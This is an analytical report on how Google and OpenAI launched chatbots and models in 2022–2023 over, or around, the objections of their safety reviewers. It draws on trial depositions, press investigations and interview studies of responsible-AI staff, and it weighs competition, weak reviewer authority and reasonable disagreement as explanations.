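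Google also had commercial reasons for caution. Fortune (2023) argued at the launch that Google had more to lose than its rivals if its chatbot misbehaved, because billions of people relied on its search engine and a backlash could hurt its advertising. Keeping Bard separate from search protected that business as well as users. This commercial motive helps explain why Google accepted limits on Bard's reach more readily than a recommendation not to launch it, though it does not make those limits less useful.

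### Bard's record after launch

On launch day, Pichai warned employees in a memo that "things will go wrong" (Prakash, 2023). The first reviews were lukewarm, and he soon compared Bard to "a souped-up Civic" in a race with more powerful cars, according to The New York Times. Critics were mostly disappointed that Bard was dull, a much milder reception than Bing's chatbot had received.

In an article that Fortune (2023) published on 27 March, a reviewer found Bard "deliberately tame most of the time". The reviewer informally tested Bard on various tasks and compared its manner with that of the Bing chatbot, which had likened a reporter to Hitler. Bard's worst lapse in tone came when the reviewer asked for a Shakespearean sonnet and one of its three drafts declared, "I love you more than words can ever say", though a love poem is a normal response to that request.

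This supports the employees who told Bloomberg that Bard was safer than its competitors, at least in terms of hostility and emotional manipulation. It has little bearing on the reviewers' objection. They feared that Bard would give people false and dangerous information, which a polite chatbot can do as easily as a rude one. A polite chatbot may even be more dangerous, since users have less reason to distrust it.

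The most telling evidence about Bard's accuracy came from Pichai. In a television interview in April 2023, Scott Pelley asked him whether Bard was producing a lot of hallucinations. "Yes, you know, which is expected," Pichai replied, adding that no one in the field had solved the problem (Fortune, 2023). He gave no figure, but a month after the launch, the head of the company was confirming that the fault his reviewers and testers had complained about was still common. He was right that competitors had the same problem, which is a reason not to single Bard out. But if Raghavan's testimony is accurate, Google had treated this fault as a reason to wait only a few months earlier.

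Neither the Times nor the Bloomberg investigation reported an injury from Bard's advice. But both came out in April, within about a month of the launch, when relatively few people had access. Such harm is also hard to trace, because a person who gets hurt following bad advice may not mention where it came from, and Google would see only the question and the answer. The lack of reported accidents in the first weeks is therefore weak evidence that the testers were wrong to worry that trusting Bard could lead to a plane crash or a diving accident.

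Bard also raised privacy concerns. In June 2023 Google was warning employees not to enter confidential material into chatbots, including Bard, according to a Reuters report that cited unnamed sources and was relayed by Fortune (2023). An updated privacy notice gave users similar advice. Human reviewers could read the conversations, and researchers had found that similar models could reproduce text they were trained on. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, whose critical paper Google had blocked, had used mathematical theorems to argue that the largest models carried unusual privacy risks. An executive presentation later warned of similar privacy violations, according to Communications Today. El Mhamdi resigned in 2023, citing "research censorship" among his reasons, and described the release of such systems as "premature deployment".

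### The break-up of the Responsible Innovation group

Gennai's group could not keep Bard from launching, but it did change how the chatbot behaved. Its review led Google to limit Bard's use of personal pronouns so that users would be less likely to treat it as human, according to a company report that Dave cites. Microsoft's ethics staff had raised the same concern about the Bing chatbot's use of "I". Gennai's group of about 30 people carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023. Most teams at Google still did not have to consult it, although every project had to pass a privacy review.

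In January 2024 Gennai suddenly left her post as head of the group, and her online profile then listed her as an adviser on ethics and compliance. Sara Tangdall, the group's lead specialist on the AI Principles, left for the software company Salesforce the same month. Google moved 90 percent of the group's staff to its trust and safety department, which fights abuse of the company's services, and left the rest in place. Four unnamed people described the changes to Dave, and Google spokesman Brian Gabriel confirmed the percentages.

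Gabriel said the move put the reviewers at the centre of a department already involved in product reviews and would strengthen their work. That is plausible, since a small group that most teams can avoid may achieve more inside a department those teams have to deal with. But he would not say how Google would review AI projects in future, and some of the people who spoke to Dave said nobody had told them either. Dave could not find out why Google had reorganised the group, and no source connects the decision to the dispute over Bard ten months earlier.

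Google released Gemini, the successor to the models behind Bard, in December 2023. By then it had moved the ethical review of its most advanced models to a Responsibility and Safety Council at Google DeepMind, the division that had developed Gemini.

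## Disputed safety approvals at OpenAI: ChatGPT, GPT-4 features and GPT-4 Turbo

The disputes at OpenAI were about what Sam Altman told, or failed to tell, the company's directors and chief technology officer. Three former directors have testified that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without informing the board. The next month, Altman reportedly assured the directors that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had approved three additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. In 2023, according to the chief technology officer, he wrongly told her that the company's lawyers saw no need for the DSB to review GPT-4 Turbo.

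Much of the evidence comes from depositions that lawyers took in 2025 for Musk's lawsuit. In a deposition, a witness testifies under oath before the trial, and the jury may later watch the recording. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* prints parts of several unsealed depositions, with the witnesses' exact words, which are garbled in some reports of the trial.

### ChatGPT and the board

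Helen Toner told a TED podcast in May 2024, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). She gave the same account in her deposition, saying she had seen screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

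Toner's fellow director Shivon Zilis remembered a stronger reaction, the "extreme concern" of the "entire board". She testified that this was the first worry about Altman she had raised internally. Her "entire board" presumably excluded Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, who were also directors. The two accounts are compatible, since a director can expect to be left out and still object.

Nobody had told OpenAI's directors that the company was about to offer the public a free chatbot, though they knew about the technology. Toner testified that OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-4 to them in the summer of 2022, months before it released ChatGPT on an older model.

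The usual reply is that the directors had little to consider, because ChatGPT was a low-key preview of a family of models that developers could already use. This has some merit. OpenAI called the chatbot a research preview, and few people expected it to become so popular. Developers could already have built similar chatbots, so a director who heard about the launch in advance might well have had no objection.

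However, a free website brings in people who would never have used the developers' version. Developers usually know that a model makes mistakes, and they can put safeguards between it and their customers, whereas members of the public read its answers directly. OpenAI had also given Microsoft, its main business partner, a few weeks' notice of the launch, so it evidently thought the news worth sharing, and emailing the directors would have taken almost no effort.

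One trial exhibit, an unfinished book by Satya Nadella and a co-author, is weak evidence against the description of ChatGPT as a minor preview. They write that Altman demonstrated "a forthcoming release of ChatGPT powered by GPT-4" at a dinner at Bill Gates's house on 24 August 2022, which would suggest that OpenAI was already planning a major launch. But the first ChatGPT did not run on GPT-4. Nadella was working on the book in 2023, when the name ChatGPT was well known, and he may have applied it to the earlier demonstration.

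No record shows a reviewer objecting to ChatGPT's release. The directors complained that OpenAI had not told them about it, which does not imply that the chatbot was unsafe or that anyone had advised against launching it. It is also unclear whether the DSB reviewed ChatGPT, or whether a chatbot built on existing models would have met the threshold for review. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI's directors were poorly informed, but ChatGPT does not belong on a list of products launched over reviewers' objections.

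### The three GPT-4 enhancements

At a meeting in December 2022, OpenAI's directors considered three enhancements to the unreleased GPT-4. Altman told them that the DSB had approved all three. Toner asked for the papers and found that the DSB had approved only one, according to the journalist Keach Hagey. This appears to have been the meeting after which an employee told Tasha McCauley, another director, about Microsoft's test in India.

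McCauley's deposition supports part of this story. A lawyer asked her whether Altman's claim about the three approvals was among the incidents that led the board to dismiss him in November 2023. "Yes, that was a factor," she replied. She was under oath, but the lawyer's question had supplied the details, and she confirmed only that the incident contributed to the dismissal. She did not say in that answer how many approvals Toner had found, so the figure of one depends on Hagey's reporting.

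Altman could have made an honest mistake. He might have thought the DSB's approval of the model covered additions to it, or someone on his staff might have told him the reviews were complete. Still, he was vouching for a safety check to directors who depended on him to know about it, and he could have asked for the same papers Toner did before he spoke. If he did not know whether the DSB had approved the enhancements, he should have told them so.

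The DSB is not known to have objected to the other two enhancements. It may have been reviewing them or not yet have received them. It is also unclear whether OpenAI released either of them before the DSB approved it. The known failure is therefore that the directors received false information while deciding what to do.

Altman had said that all three enhancements had been approved, but Toner discovered the error when she asked to see the written approvals. This gave the directors a reason to check what he told them next. Toner testified that no single action had led to Altman's dismissal, which she attributed to a "pattern of behavior".

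### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers' advice

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the board dismissed Altman. Mira Murati described the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo's review in a video deposition that the jury watched on 6 May 2026.

Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that Altman told Murati the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021. She said there was "misalignment" between Kwon's account and Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling her the truth, she answered "No".

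Peters does not name the model, but *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* notes that the New Yorker had identified it as GPT-4 Turbo. A lawyer also asked McCauley whether Altman's false claim about the legal department's advice on GPT-4 Turbo had been a reason for dismissing him. "Yes, that — that we saw screenshots to that effect," she said.

Murati's check kept the review in place. If she had believed Altman, GPT-4 Turbo could have gone to customers without it, and she would have thought the lawyers had approved this. As a senior executive, she could question the chief executive's word and go straight to the general counsel. A junior employee with the same doubt might not have been able or willing to do so. Peters does not report what the DSB concluded about the model, so it is unclear whether the review made it any safer.

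Murati's testimony also leaves Altman's intentions uncertain. Kwon might have told him that no contract strictly required a review, and Altman might have taken this as permission to skip it. Or Altman might have known that Kwon had said nothing of the kind. Peters writes that Murati testified that Altman "lied", but in the exchange he quotes, she said only that the statement was untrue, not that Altman knew it was. Kwon is the obvious person to ask, because he knows what he told each of them.

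### Two mistakes in reports of the trial

Some accounts of the trial give the impression that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without review. On 7 May, the day after the jury watched Murati's deposition, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, about how nonprofit boards should behave. According to Piedmont Exedra, Molo claimed that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

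Schizer, an expert witness whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, gave his opinion on facts that Molo asked him to assume. He did not testify that they were true. Murati's account contradicts the first assumption, because she made sure that the DSB reviewed the model. The review probably came before the release, since Murati was responding to a claim that the model could skip review and would have achieved little by waiting until customers had it. Peters does not give the date, however, so the review could conceivably have followed the release, as the approval of the India test did.

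Schizer's principle may still apply to the second assumption. A board has good reason to object if a chief executive gives a false account of legal advice about safety, even if a colleague catches the error in time. That is a less serious charge than releasing an unreviewed model, but the evidence for it is much stronger.

Business Insider made a different mistake in *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, merging the GPT-4 Turbo dispute with the India test. In the deposition that Heath printed, the lawyer asked the witness about the two in separate questions, with a question about ChatGPT in between. The India question was about a test of GPT-4, and the Turbo question did not mention India.

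Merging the two episodes obscures the fact that the India test went ahead without a review, whereas Murati insisted on one for GPT-4 Turbo and, by her account, got it.

### Altman's and OpenAI's answers

Altman testified on 12 May 2026 to defend himself against Musk's accusation that he had "stole[n] a charity" (Ruwitch, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's honesty in their questions, citing the testimony of Murati, Toner and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026).

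Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it. He said Musk had pressed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted control to pass to his children after his death. If true, this is a good reason to doubt that Musk sued only to protect OpenAI's original mission. It is irrelevant to what Altman told Murati about the lawyers' advice, and it is not clear whether Altman disputes her account of that conversation. When The Verge asked him why the board had lost trust in him, he said that would be "a better question for them".

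In its formal answer to the lawsuit, which charged it with betraying its purpose, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had pursued one mission since its founding in December 2015, to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all humanity. That charge is broader than a dispute over the approval of one model.

OpenAI's lawyers questioned Sutskever about the dispute in October 2025. In 2023 he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", part of which dealt with Altman's account of the legal advice. Asked by Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, Sutskever said he had not discussed the matter with Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. When she asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, he replied that he had once thought he knew but now realised he had not.

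Eddy's questions suggest a possible defence, that the model was reviewed and that Altman may never have opposed the review. A lawyer's questions are not evidence, but Murati's testimony supports the claim that the model was reviewed. The claim that Altman never opposed the review would be hard to reconcile with her account, unless he was only passing on what he believed the lawyers had said.

OpenAI had also tried to separate Altman's dismissal from safety. In March 2024 it announced that WilmerHale, the law firm it had hired to investigate, had attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety as a cause. Toner has also rejected the idea that a technical advance frightened the directors. But the directors' complaints about the three enhancements and GPT-4 Turbo involved both trust and safety, because they concerned whether Altman had told the truth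 about safety reviews. The directors could have thought GPT-4 was safe and still dismissed Altman because they could not trust what he said about its approvals.

### The weight of the testimony

The main witnesses differed in how much they knew for themselves, and each had ties that could have coloured their evidence.

| Witness | First-hand knowledge | Interests and ties |
|---|---|---|
| Mira Murati | Her conversations with Altman and Kwon about a new model | Backed Altman's return in 2023; later founded a rival company |
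| Helen Toner | How she learned of ChatGPT; reportedly, the papers on the three enhancements | Voted to dismiss Altman; left the board after his return |
| Tasha McCauley | What the board heard from Altman; screenshots about GPT-4 Turbo | Voted to dismiss Altman; left the board after his return |
| Ilya Sutskever | Little about the approvals, since he relied on Murati | Voted to dismiss Altman, then changed his mind; still has a financial interest in OpenAI |
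| Shivon Zilis | How she and other directors reacted to ChatGPT's release | Executive at Musk's companies and mother of four of his children |

Three people testified under oath about the GPT-4 Turbo episode, but their evidence seems to come from a single source, Murati. Sutskever testified that the screenshots in his memo's section on GPT-4 Turbo came from her. McCauley received that memo, so the screenshots she mentioned were probably the same ones.

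Murati is nevertheless a fairly strong source, because she spoke to both Altman and Kwon. The screenshots also date from 2023, so she was not relying entirely on memory. She exchanged 78 text messages with Altman over 14 hours about his possible reinstatement, according to The Verge, and testified that his dismissal had put OpenAI "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She also recalled Musk "creating chaos" among the company's executives, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Her evidence was awkward for both sides, so it is hard to dismiss as a favour to either. However, she runs a company that competes with OpenAI.

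Under hostile questioning from Eddy, Sutskever conceded that he had never checked a serious accusation with the person best placed to confirm it. He said that second-hand knowledge should be an invitation to investigate further. Some of Zilis's answers in court differed slightly from those in her deposition, and Eddy remarked sarcastically that her "long-lost memories" had been recovered. These differences are a reason to treat Zilis's description of the directors' feelings with caution, though Toner independently supports her main point that the board had no notice of ChatGPT.

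Questioning by lawyers also has limits, because each side asks what helps its client and neither may ask the question that would settle what happened. The lawyer described a list of incidents, and McCauley mostly answered yes. Her answers are good evidence of why the directors dismissed Altman, but weaker evidence of exactly what he said on each occasion. A historian would have asked her for his words and any explanation he gave.

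The trial evidence also calls for care because Musk, the plaintiff, owned xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, and was asking the court to remove Altman. His lawyers had good reason to present the worst incidents they could find and leave out the reviews that went smoothly, so the trial provides little evidence of how often OpenAI's executives misreported the DSB's decisions. But the main evidence about GPT-4 Turbo, Murati's screenshots and Sutskever's memo, was written for people inside the company before Musk first sued in February 2024.

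### The verdict

During the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that it "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). The jury did not have to decide whether to believe Murati or Altman, because on 18 May 2026 the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They took about 90 minutes (Gold and Delouya, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it as her own and said that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it.

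The decision had little to do with the safety approvals. The jury found that any harm to Musk had come before a cut-off date, which was August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022 depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). All three episodes came later, starting with ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The lawsuit was about OpenAI's conversion from a charity into a business, and the disputes over approvals came up as evidence about Altman's honesty and the company's commitment to its mission.

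Both sides claimed more than the jury had decided. William Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jury had found only that Musk sued too late, which doesn't establish his motives. Musk complained on X that the judge and jury had ruled only on a "calendar technicality", as CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported. He was right that they had not ruled on the merits, but he also wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, which the court had not found.

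A decision on the merits of Musk's lawsuit might not have resolved the disputes over approvals. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, the jurors would have considered whether OpenAI's founders had misused Musk's donations and broken promises to him to enrich themselves. They could have decided either way without determining what Kwon had told Altman or why Altman thought the DSB had approved three enhancements. Musk said he would appeal, but a ruling on whether he sued in time would not settle the disputes over approvals either.

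## What the launches have in common and where they differ

The five disputed episodes differ in who objected, how much power the reviewers had and how much the people in charge knew.

| Episode | Who objected or was bypassed | Formal force of the review | Who decided | Did the objection reach them unaltered? | Safeguards added | Before or after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India test, late 2022 | The DSB, which Microsoft bypassed; reportedly OpenAI, on weak evidence | Apparently compulsory; power to refuse unclear | Someone at Microsoft whom no source names | Unknown | None reported, though the test was small | Probably before |
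| Bing, February 2023 | Microsoft ethicists and other staff; reportedly OpenAI | Advisory; Microsoft says a predecessor of the DSB approved the release | Satya Nadella and other Microsoft executives | Unknown | Search results, filters and a waiting list; a limit on turns after launch | Nadella's decision before, launch after |
| Bard, March 2023 | Two of Google's reviewers | Advisory | A group of senior leaders | Probably not, since Jen Gennai changed the evaluation | A waiting list, warnings and a limit on exchanges | After |
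| Three GPT-4 features, December 2022 | The directors, misinformed about DSB approvals | Apparently compulsory | Unknown | No known objection | None reported | After |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Mira Murati, misinformed about legal advice | Apparently compulsory | Murati sent it to the DSB; unknown who approved the launch | No known objection | The DSB's review | After |

The objections to Bing and Bard are the best documented. Madhyamam reports, second-hand, that OpenAI also advised against the India test. No source describes anyone advising against the GPT-4 features or GPT-4 Turbo. In these last three episodes, the main complaint is that somebody skipped the DSB or gave colleagues a false account of its work. A single explanation for all five episodes would have to cover both executives who went ahead against advice and people who acted as if they didn't need advice.

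### Competition

Competition explains Bard's timing well. Google had refused for years to release LaMDA, then changed course within weeks of ChatGPT's success. Google says the model had improved, but a better model is unlikely to have led the company to declare a "code red".

ChatGPT's surprising success is a weaker explanation for Microsoft's decisions, because two of them came before its release at the end of November 2022. The Times, in the article carried by Communications Today, attributed both companies' appetite for risk to that success, but the same article dates Nadella's push for AI in every product to the summer of 2022 and the break-up of the Ethics and Society team to October. ChatGPT may have made Microsoft hurry more, but it can't have caused those two decisions.

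Those decisions still fit if Microsoft saw Google Search as the rival. Google had publicly demonstrated LaMDA in 2021, so Microsoft had reason to fear that Google would be first to put a chatbot into a search engine.

Google had dominated search for many years, so the rivalry alone cannot explain why Microsoft ran an unreviewed test in late 2022. That year, OpenAI gave Microsoft a much better model, which made an old ambition practical. This is a different motive from fear of falling behind. By December, Google was responding to a product the public was already using, whereas Microsoft could have waited a few weeks for the DSB that autumn without losing existing customers.

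Google's "Green Lane" presentation and John Montgomery's recorded remarks at Microsoft are evidence of competitive pressure inside those companies. No witness or document connects Altman's disputed statements about the DSB to a competitor. OpenAI was ahead of its competitors in December 2022 and may have hurried to protect its lead, but this is a guess. Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back shows that competition still left executives some choice.

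### Weak authority

If reviewers can only advise, executives can overrule them for any reason they find strong enough, including competition. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google manager who is president of the Signal Foundation, took roughly this view of Google in the Bloomberg article carried by Insurance Journal. She said ethics work would ultimately fail unless companies positioned it "to take precedence over profit and growth".

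This explanation fits Bard best because, by Gennai's account, her reviewers were not supposed to recommend for or against the launch. It also fits the warnings Microsoft employees wrote in 2022, which had no known formal status.

Gennai's group had blocked some earlier products, however, including image generators. The most likely reason it failed to block Bard is that Google's leaders wanted Bard much more. If so, the group could stop a product only when no senior executive was determined to release it.

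Rumman Chowdhury, who led an ethics team at Twitter, thinks a team's place in the company matters more than people usually acknowledge. In Hindustan Times' *World lacks rigorous scientific methods to test AI safety* (2026), she said her team was an engineering unit within the core product. She considers policy and research teams worse placed because they "have to be invited to the product table".

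The Bing launch suggests that specialists who work alongside engineers may make a product safer without gaining any power to delay it. The few people left in Microsoft's Ethics and Society team attended the chatbot's daily meetings, and there is no sign that they influenced the launch date. Chowdhury's own team was well placed by her standard, but it was disbanded after Musk took over Twitter.

Weak authority explains the episodes involving the DSB less well, since its review was apparently compulsory. There would also have been little reason to tell the directors that the DSB had approved all three GPT-4 features if nobody had cared about its opinion. The DSB's main weakness in these cases was that it lacked information. It could not review a test it had not heard of, and the directors only learned what it had actually approved because Helen Toner asked for the documents.

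The directors had more power than anyone else in the table, since they could dismiss the chief executive, but they took years to use it. According to Fortune, Toner said that Altman could find an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for each incident, but that the four directors who dismissed him eventually concluded that they couldn't believe what he told them.

The two OpenAI episodes may therefore reflect one executive's conduct more than the weakness of safety review in general. The New Yorker described a similar dispute over Altman's plan, reported in February 2024, for a huge chip company. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Altman insisted at an internal meeting that OpenAI's safety teams had been "looped in". Jan Leike, who led one of those teams, messaged him to urge him not to suggest falsely that the teams had approved the plan.

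Tasha McCauley testified that the directors were hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty (Piedmont Exedra), which suggests that the problem had spread beyond him. Murati described it more narrowly. TechYes (2026) quotes her as saying that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related", so her testimony should not be read as a judgment on all of OpenAI's safety work.

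### Reasonable disagreement

A third possibility is that executives understood the objections and honestly disagreed. There is a good case for this, though journalists writing about whistleblowers have little reason to dwell on it.

Google's leaders knew that chatbots invented facts and had told their staff so. According to Gennai, the senior leaders who approved Bard set conditions, agreeing to "a limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Executives might well set such conditions if they accepted a reviewer's description of the risks but disagreed that the product must wait.

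The reviewers could not have proved the executives wrong. It is easy to show that a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice about diving, but much harder to estimate how many people will ask about diving, believe the answer and act on it. Chowdhury said in 2026 that the industry still had no rigorous way to test such models. She dismissed red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, as "a bunch of people in a room hacking at a model". If she is right, both the reviewers and the executives relied largely on judgement in early 2023.

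Some people with less to gain from a quick launch were not very alarmed either. Several Google employees told Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks, and others thought early public use would improve the technology faster. Nathan Labenz, who had seen some of GPT-4's worst behaviour while testing it for OpenAI, supported its release. Even Rosie Campbell, who criticised the India test in court, said the model did not present a huge risk, according to TechCrunch.

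Reviewers and executives also have different jobs. Colleagues may blame a reviewer for a harm she failed to foresee but will seldom blame her for the benefits users missed during a delay. An executive has the opposite incentive. A company that did whatever its most worried employee advised would release very little, so overruling a reviewer is not misconduct in itself.

But people can only disagree with an objection they have heard. If Gennai removed the recommendation to block Bard, as two unnamed people say, Google's senior leaders may never have known it had been made. In India, Microsoft gave people answers from GPT-4 before the DSB had considered it. OpenAI's directors could not sensibly weigh the risks of the three features while they believed the DSB had approved them all. Murati was nearly in the same position with GPT-4 Turbo.

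The order of events at Microsoft also counts against this explanation. Nadella decided the technology was ready the same summer the company's specialists were doing their first rapid evaluation of GPT-4, and Hanna Wallach's main work on harmful content in Bing came later. He may have meant only that the technology was good enough to build with. If he also meant that it was safe enough to release, he decided before most of the evidence existed. Kent Walker's message to Google's review council raises the same doubt.

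The explanation that executives reasonably disagreed with the warning is most convincing for the public launch of Bing. Microsoft had added safeguards, OpenAI had reportedly given its warning directly, and, by Microsoft's account, the companies' joint review had approved the release. But it is still not known what the executives thought of the warning. A dated note that stated the objection and gave a reason for rejecting it would be good evidence that they had weighed it, but no such note is publicly known for any of the five episodes.

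### Interviews with responsible-AI staff

Interview research suggests that people who review ordinary AI products don't have an easier time, so the race to release chatbots probably doesn't fully explain why these launches went ahead over reviewers' objections.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom did or had done ethics work at technology companies. The companies had from about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees. Four interviewees worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The interviews lasted 30 to 70 minutes, and the researchers also spent about 40 hours in 2022 observing talks, conferences and webinars.

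Their interviewees seldom met open hostility. Colleagues usually agreed that ethics mattered, then said they had to get to launch. Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when changing it was expensive. Reviews went better when they happened early in the design. One former engineer said that no vice president would support the ethics team "getting in the way of somebody's product launch".

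The second obstacle was the difficulty of measuring harm. Companies rewarded staff for results such as revenue and monthly users, and ethics workers struggled to produce comparable numbers. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to find evidence that it would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, and he never saw anyone succeed in doing so.

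When one interviewee recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked him what score they needed and suggested 80 or 85 percent. Gennai mentioned the same two figures when she told her group that Google might accept less than 99 percent on fairness. The match is probably a coincidence, but in both cases people were discussing a pass mark without having agreed how much unfairness was acceptable.

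Frequent reorganisations also broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on in place of formal power. The intern, for example, had three bosses in three months. Microsoft moved most of its Ethics and Society team while preparing the Bing chatbot, which may have had the same effect.

People who objected took a personal risk because they had so little formal support. One interviewee left a company where he had started the ethics work because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel a launch, with no protection if he did. A former Google employee told Bloomberg that managers discouraged work on fairness to the point that it affected the employee's performance review.

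Ali and colleagues call the result decoupling, a term from the sociology of organisations. It can mean that staff do not follow a company's policy, or that they follow it and it achieves little. The first happened at Microsoft, whose staff did not follow the review process in India, and the second at Google, whose reviewers completed their review of Bard before the company launched it over their objections.

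The study was published in June 2023, but its fieldwork began in 2022, so much of what the interviewees described probably happened before the chatbot race. This suggests that weak authority explains why reviewers lose better than competition does. But the study is small, and frustrated people may have been more willing to talk. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements. The researchers disguised the companies' names, so readers cannot tell whether any interviewee worked on the products in the table. One of the four researchers worked at Google.

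*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. More than 120 mentioned that companies often gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Many described understaffed ethics teams that had to keep to product teams' timetables. Leaders often resisted when the work would cost money or delay a launch.

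Those 120 studies do not measure how often reviewers lose an argument. Most of the 161 relied on interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only three reported watching people at work. People asked about the obstacles in their jobs will describe obstacles, and a reviewer who quietly persuaded a team to fix something may not think to mention it.

Deng and colleagues also found progress. Studies since 2023 describe regular fairness testing, compulsory checklists, internal audits and oversight committees. In one research project, 26 people interviewed in 2020 and again in 2023 thought their field was treating AI ethics as more important than before. Attention to ethics therefore grew around the time Microsoft and Google launched their chatbots. Companies may have taken the work more seriously than before but still given the launch date priority.

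Five of the review's nine authors, including Wallach, work at Microsoft Research. Their employer would benefit if they reported progress, but they describe the lack of organisational support as perhaps the field's most salient challenge. This makes the finding somewhat more credible than the same complaint from a company's critics.

People working on chatbots told researchers that existing tools were poor at detecting invented answers, emotional manipulation and an inappropriate tone. Bing's chatbot had all three faults in February 2023. A veto would not have helped Microsoft's reviewers with faults that their tests were unlikely to find.

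Product teams can also resist review without any pressure from above. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) draws on 11 meetings and four working sessions that its researchers attended at one technology organisation between April and November 2023. They had planned to improve the organisation's templates, checklists and audits, but found that the more pressing problem was that staff felt little connection to these procedures and resisted using them. The researchers warn against generalising from a single organisation, but the India test could have a similarly ordinary explanation if the engineers did not think the DSB's review applied to them.

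### Leaks, missing cases and hindsight

Most of these episodes are known because somebody broke a confidence or a court obtained private documents. The India test became public after Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI and spoke to a newspaper. The account of Bard's altered evaluation first came from unnamed people, and no reported testimony covers it. The best evidence is about OpenAI, partly because Musk sued OpenAI and Microsoft but not Google.

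Gennai's group carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, but nobody has published how many of them stopped or improved a product. Nor has anyone published how often a manager removed a recommendation to block a product, as happened with Bard, so that case could be an exception or one of many. Press coverage doesn't fill the gap, because reporters have no launch to cover when reviewers stop a product and can't easily tell when a review has improved one.

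Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former Google workers, while 80,000 employees tested Bard. Even if the 18 accurately described everything they saw, their accounts may not reflect how review usually went. But the unreported cases may include failures as well as successes. The India test stayed secret for about 18 months, and some people who declined to talk to Ali and colleagues may have had worse stories than those who agreed. We know from the reported episodes that such failures can happen, but not how common they are.

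A few years without a disaster after 2023 would also be weak evidence about whether the reviewers' objections were sound. If reviewers correctly gave each of five launches an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, there would still be a 77 percent chance that none of them did. The executives would then seem to have been right, and the reviewers to have worried about nothing, even though the reviewers' estimate was accurate.

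People who objected can also seem more prescient in hindsight than they were. For example, OpenAI's reported warning about unhinged replies became public only after the behavior of Bing's chatbot was widely known. The warnings Microsoft employees wrote in 2022 are more reliable evidence of what people feared beforehand. Chowdhury sees bias on both sides in AI testing generally. She says companies test only for the harms they want to find, while critics keep looking until they get the result they wanted.

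No one can observe what a delay would have achieved. Bard's reviewers reportedly wanted Google to block its imminent release, but no one has reported how long they wanted Google to wait or what it would have had to fix before they agreed to a launch. Two more months might or might not have made Bard more accurate.

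## Whether a binding review would have changed these launches

A veto for reviewers would probably not have stopped the India test or the Bing launch, and might not have stopped Bard. Microsoft ran the India test without waiting for the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), and the board could not have vetoed a test that Microsoft did not submit to it. Microsoft says a predecessor of the DSB approved Bing's release, so that body presumably would not have used a veto. Google could not have launched Bard in March 2023 if the two reviewers who evaluated it had held a veto. But Google would more naturally have given the veto to the head of their group, Jen Gennai, who reportedly removed their recommendation against the launch.

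### Who decides in 2026

An appendix to the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes safety review advisory. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to release the model and accept the remaining risk. OpenAI says its leaders can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". They appoint the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision within the group.

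The directors can overrule the chief executive, as they could under the first framework, from December 2023. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported that the company later turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent board committee that could delay a release. Under the 2025 text, the committee can review decisions and demand reports. But the appendix does not require anyone to tell the directors when the group has advised against a release, and directors who do not know about an objection have little reason to use their power.

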